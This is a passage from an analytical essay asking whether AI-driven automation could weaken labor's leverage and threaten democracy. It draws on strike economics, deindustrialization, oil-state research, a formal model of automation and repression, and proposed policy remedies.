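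Suppose that an AI system can do each striker's job for $250 a day. Employers normally hire people instead, because their wages are only $200, so there is full employment and workers seem as necessary as ever. But when the strike begins, employers switch to AI, which costs them an extra $50 a day per worker. They will accept that for a long time to avoid a reform that they expect to cost them more, while the strikers go without pay. If the price of the AI system later falls to $20 a day, employers will replace the workers permanently, and the workers will no longer be able to strike.

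Labor leverage can therefore shrink well before anyone loses a job, because the cost of the substitute limits what a strike can win.

The example assumes that employers can switch overnight. They would need enough computing power, robots for physical work, and AI systems already trained for the job. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work but not repair the power grid, a strike by a few thousand electricians might stop everything, including the AI. Usmani's point about key jobs and scarce skills would then matter more, though a small group would hold that power and might use it to seek higher pay instead of rights for everyone. A general strike also brings crowds into the streets, and keeping the factories open with AI would not offset that.

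Rising wages would not prove that workers were safe either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the US labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. It also estimates that further automation could lower the share again while raising average wages. Kulveit and colleagues use different data, in which the US share stayed near 60% for more than a century, but they also describe a scenario in which wages rise for a while as AI spreads and then collapse before automation is complete.

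As of late 2026, American employers still need people. AI can do a growing range of skilled work, particularly in software, yet *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. One reason is that the labor force shrank by a million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), which adds that investment in AI is helping to create factory jobs. Hourly pay rose by only 3% while prices rose by 3.7%, even though workers should be able to bargain for more when they are scarce. Strikes can still win limits on AI, as American screenwriters and actors showed in 2023, although the writers' agreement left open whether studios may train AI on their scripts, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical,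 and Social Transformation* (2026). Scandinavian unions negotiated over workplace computers in the 1970s, but *Participatory AI* (2025) finds that collective agreements today largely leave out the design of AI systems. The claim that labor is dispensable is thus a forecast, and employment figures are little help in judging how soon it might come true.

### An elite that needs no labor

A more hopeful possibility can also be inferred from the 1992 book's account of landowners, though the book does not apply that account to AI. Landowners fought democracy hardest where they depended on cheap labor. A company that runs on AI and employs hardly anyone does not depend on cheap labor, so its owners would gain little from holding down wages or breaking unions. They would therefore lose one of the strongest motives that elites have had for opposing democracy.

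Owners who no longer needed workers would still fear for their property, as estate owners and the nineteenth-century bourgeoisie did. If AI produced most of a country's income, the AI's owners would be the obvious people to tax, and Drutman and Mounk expect the rich to resist democracy more as they have more to lose. Von Knebel's point about movable wealth also applies, since a company can copy software to another country but cannot easily move a data center and its power supply out of a tax collector's reach.

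How hard the owners fought would probably depend on what voters asked for. An estate owner could lose the labor his business depended on if his laborers won their freedom, whereas an AI company can pay a heavy tax and keep operating. Owners might also accept elections if they expected to control the outcome, as Chile's landowners did in 1874. An elite with very persuasive AI might accept them for the same reason.

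## Whether an established democracy would fall

Democracy could outlast the labor leverage that helped to win it, because people in today's democracies already have the vote and would still have it right after AI took over their jobs. The Belgian workers who called general strikes were trying to get the vote, and in 1890 a government could keep workers out of politics by leaving the law as it was. A government that wants to do so now has to cancel elections, rig them or ignore the results, and it needs officials, judges and soldiers who will go along. Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier theory relies on this difference, since extending the vote reassured the poor only because it was hard to reverse.

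Democracies have fallen even when every government still needed workers. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* counts 28 countries with competitive elections and votes for all men after the First World War, or 42% of all independent states. By 1940, democratic breakdowns and war had cut the number to 13.

Huber and Stephens write in Democracy and Autocracy that "the have-nots need to be organized to achieve and stabilize democracy". If they are right, the survival of an established democracy depends largely on whether people who lose their leverage at work can stay organized. No country has yet run without its people's labor, so the evidence has to come from economic models and from countries that lost their factories or depend on oil.

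### Democracies that lost their factories

Manufacturing supplied more than a fifth of Europe's jobs in 1970 and less than a tenth by the mid-2010s, as Boix reports in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021). Union membership in the United States fell from a third of workers just after the Second World War to about a tenth. Western Europe and the United States still hold competitive elections, so a democracy can survive without a large industrial workforce. But Van Noort found that countries with more manufacturing jobs were more likely to stay democratic, so losing those jobs may have weakened these democracies without ending them.

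Huber and Stephens believe it has. They wrote their book between 1985 and 1990 and now call it "very much a book about democracy in the industrial age", a limit they wish they had stated. Since then, factory closures have shrunk the unions and weakened their alliances with political parties. Unions once gave their members material protection, a sense of community and a connection to a party that wanted their votes, but many people in insecure, low-skilled jobs now have none of these. Huber and Stephens argue that right-wing populists recruit these people by offering them a group to belong to and someone to blame.

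In the past, elites turned to the military when organized workers threatened their interests. Huber and Stephens think the greater danger today is that poorly organized voters will desert the established parties. Writers on AI mostly worry that powerful people will shut everyone else out of politics once they no longer need them. Deindustrialization suggests that voters might instead elect a leader who dismantles democracy.

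Protest does not make up for missing organizations. In Ecuador and Bolivia, popular movements forced governments out of office but had no strong party to turn their demands into laws. Huber and Stephens conclude that these movements did more harm than good to democratic institutions.

Deindustrialization only partly resembles the AI scenario, because employment shifted to services instead of disappearing. Employers still needed workers, and governments still taxed their wages. Rich democracies have survived with weaker unions, but never in an economy where employers needed hardly any workers.

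Some elected governments weakened unions deliberately. In the same issue, the political scientist Adam Dean examines developing countries that opened their markets to imports in the 1980s and 1990s. Unions opposed this because it threatened their members' jobs, and Dean finds that democracies were more likely to open their markets if they also jailed union leaders, banned strikes or restricted the right to organize. Turkey returned to elections in 1983 but kept the military government's strike bans, and it cut trade barriers while union leaders were on trial and could be sentenced to death. In Argentina, the metalworkers' union shrank from 300,000 members to 60,000 during President Carlos Menem's reforms in the early 1990s.

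Dean suspects that weaker unions later left such countries more exposed to authoritarian leaders, but calls this speculation. Whether they were full democracies before then depends on the definition. Dean counts a country as democratic if it has competitive elections, broad suffrage and basic limits on executive power. The 1992 book also requires freedom of association, so a government that jails union leaders falls short of its standard even if it holds every election on time. A government with AI surveillance could suppress unions more thoroughly, and the country might still look democratic because it holds elections.

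### Democracies with oil money

Oil-funded rentier states are closer to what the AI writers expect. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018), a post on the research blog Political Violence at a Glance, sums up the argument that oil harms democracy as "no taxation, no representation".

Many studies have found that oil-rich countries are less democratic than others. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparing countries in this way cannot show that oil is the cause. A weak state and a lack of other industries, for example, might leave a country both dependent on oil and ruled by a dictator. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil made countries less democratic. In an earlier draft (2008), they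 found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and either the undermining of democracy or less complete transitions to it.

Andersen and Ross replied in *The big oil change* (2014) that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and collected the money themselves. Haber and Menaldo may be right about the earlier period, but since about 1980 oil has made transitions to democracy less likely. Lall (2017) repeated Haber and Menaldo's analysis with statistical estimates in place of missing data, and the results supported Andersen and Ross.

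The effect also seems to reverse when oil production falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had been falling for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 had become more democratic, and on average the group democratized faster than the general trend. Governments that lose oil income presumably have to turn back to their citizens for money.

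This is good evidence that a state's dependence on its people helps them win democracy, but much weaker evidence that a democracy falls when that dependence ends, because Andersen and Ross's reply is about dictatorships that fail to become democratic. Norway had been a democracy for about seventy years when it found oil in the late 1960s, and it has remained one. By then its voters had parties, unions and a parliament that let them decide what happened to the money.

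Even Norway is not a test of full automation, because oil enriched the government without replacing nurses, teachers or bus drivers, who went on working, paying taxes and sometimes striking. AI could enrich the government and also take away these workers' bargaining power. Not every democracy with oil has survived, either. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while relying heavily on oil, but Huber and Stephens now list it among the countries that have become fully authoritarian.

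### When a coup costs less than taxes

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, use a mathematical model to study how capitalists would respond to automation. In the model, capitalists own the machines, workers live on wages, and the government at first represents the capitalists. Some workers get a chance to revolt, and if enough of them do, they overthrow the regime and take the income from capital.

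Each worker has to decide without knowing how many others will join. Someone who joins gives up a wage, so higher wages make workers more cautious, while a larger income from capital makes revolt more tempting. Suppose that the government neither redistributes income nor represses anyone, and that revolt has no direct cost beyond the lost wage. The regime then survives with probability

(1/β) × (labor share ÷ capital share),

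where β measures how large the reward for a successful revolt is compared with capital income per worker.

Suppose the supply of labor is 10 and β is 3. In the market equilibrium, companies automate tasks until machines and workers cost the same, and each unit of labor and of capital earns 1. The reward for revolt is three times the capital income per worker.

| Capital | Labor share | Wage | Reward for a successful revolt | Chance that the regime survives |
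|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 1 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| 20 | 33% | 1 | 6 | 17% |

Wages never fall in this example. Revolt becomes more likely only because there is more to take. No single company has a reason to slow down, since its own machines barely change the risk.

A government acting for all the owners can limit automation, and it can also share income with workers or repress them. Sharing becomes more expensive as automation advances, with the tax rate approaching one half in the main version of the model, while repression costs a fixed share of output. As capital grows, the government therefore eventually chooses repression, unless the threat of revolt is weak.

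Acemoglu and colleagues then consider a country that starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority and vote for the highest tax the state is able to collect. Owners can either pay it or overthrow democracy and pay for repression. When the amount of capital is very large, they prefer a coup if the tax rate exceeds

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R),

where R is the cost of repression as a share of output and χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds anyway.

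Suppose that owners earn $100 and χ is 0.05. If R is 0.65, repression costs them $65. They have a 95% chance of keeping the other $35, so a coup is worth about $33 to them, and they will tolerate taxes up to about 67%. If R falls to 0.20, a coup is worth $76, and any tax above 24% gives them a reason to stage one. These values of R are only illustrations, but Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI could make repression cheaper. Many rich democracies already collect more than 24% of national income in tax, although workers now pay much of it.

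When there is this much capital, workers earn almost none of the country's income, but owners will still accept a 50% tax if R is 0.65. In this model, then, labor losing its leverage is not enough to end democracy. Repression must also cost owners less than the taxes it would let them avoid.

In the model, automation makes people more threatening because it gives them more to gain from a revolt, whereas in the AI arguments about gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse, it makes them easier to ignore. Strikes play no part, since the model assumes that the potential rebels are a small share of the workforce and that production hardly suffers without them. A job matters only because it gives a worker something to lose. The two approaches would lead to the same conclusion if AI made repression so cheap and effective that a revolt had no chance.

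Some of the model's assumptions may overstate the likelihood of a coup. In the model, voters always choose the highest possible tax, even if a lower one would prevent a coup, and owners act together easily. Real governments have also responded to similar unrest in different ways. Mexico repressed miners who feared that machines would replace them, whereas US authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners. But the model also leaves out lobbying and campaign donations, which Acemoglu and colleagues say could make a coup unnecessary.

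### Whether voters could correct course

Boix is more optimistic about rich democracies. Politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to help voters harmed by AI, through education, welfare spending or limits on the technology itself. If the help works, social conflict eases and democracy becomes safer. Dictators are much less likely to do this, especially if AI does not harm the people who keep them in power.

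The historical record supports some of this optimism. Boix counts 69 breakdowns of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with an annual income per person below $2,500, and none in a country above $10,000. Perhaps rich countries were safe only because their incomes were fairly equal, which AI could change. Boix replies that rich countries have largely eliminated the extreme poverty that used to cause revolutions. Very rich people may also resist taxes less, because an extra dollar matters less to them. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, an extra dollar doesn't matter less to owners as they get richer, which helps explain why the model predicts coups that Boix does not expect.

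The count ends in 2007, so it misses more recent democratic backsliding. More importantly, every rich democracy in it still needed its people's work, so the count cannot show whether wealth would protect a democracy that did not need that work.

Elections can correct course only if the shock is not too large or sudden and politicians still answer to voters. In US federal elections, the richest 0.01% of households gave 10–15% of campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40% in 2012. They once gave about as much as unions, but four times as much by 2012. Boix warns that AI's owners could use their growing income to gain more political influence than the majority.

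The owners of AI might also be able to pressure a government more directly. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) imagines a worst-case scenario in which a few AI companies cut off systems that a country relies on, the equivalent of a strike against the entire country. The owners of AI, instead of workers, would then have the power to stop the economy, and an elected government might give in without a coup.

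Boix expects greater danger in poorer countries. Many of them built up industry by offering foreign companies cheap labor, and those companies could move production closer to their customers once machines do the work. The governments of these poorer countries would have less money to help people who lost their jobs. Democracies could become more fragile and dictatorships less likely to democratize.

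### What the proposed remedies would restore

In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) suggest ways to keep AI from increasing inequality and weakening democracy. These remedies would restore different sources of popular power, and some would stop working sooner than others.

Bell and Korinek want governments to promote unions and give workers a say in how employers use technology, especially in white-collar jobs. These policies would strengthen workers' organization and support strikes for as long as employers need the strikers. A union that could no longer win a strike could still campaign and get its members to vote.

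They also want tax systems to stop favoring machines over people, and research funding to encourage AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Keeping people employed would preserve both workers' leverage and the state's dependence on their taxes. But this becomes harder as AI gets cheaper. If a worker costs $200 a day and an AI system that does the same job costs $20, the government would need to tax the AI $180 a day to make the worker competitive.

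If AI causes mass unemployment, Bell and Korinek suggest finding other ways to distribute income. That would protect people from poverty and leave them able to support a party or a union, but it would not make anyone depend on these people. Boix proposes giving each person some capital at birth, perhaps paid for by a tax on robots, and letting them use the returns as adults. People would own part of the capital that replaced them, and a government might find it harder to confiscate their property than to cut a benefit.

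Other proposals would protect the vote directly or limit the power of those who might override it. Bell and Korinek recommend public campaign financing and letting citizens allocate part of public budgets. Like Carvalho, they favor stronger competition policy, which could stop a few companies from controlling AI.

None of these measures raises the cost of repression, which determines whether a coup is worthwhile in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Boix comes closer by calling for strict privacy laws and independent agencies to supervise how governments use personal information. Keeping human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, would serve the same purpose, even if employers no longer needed workers.
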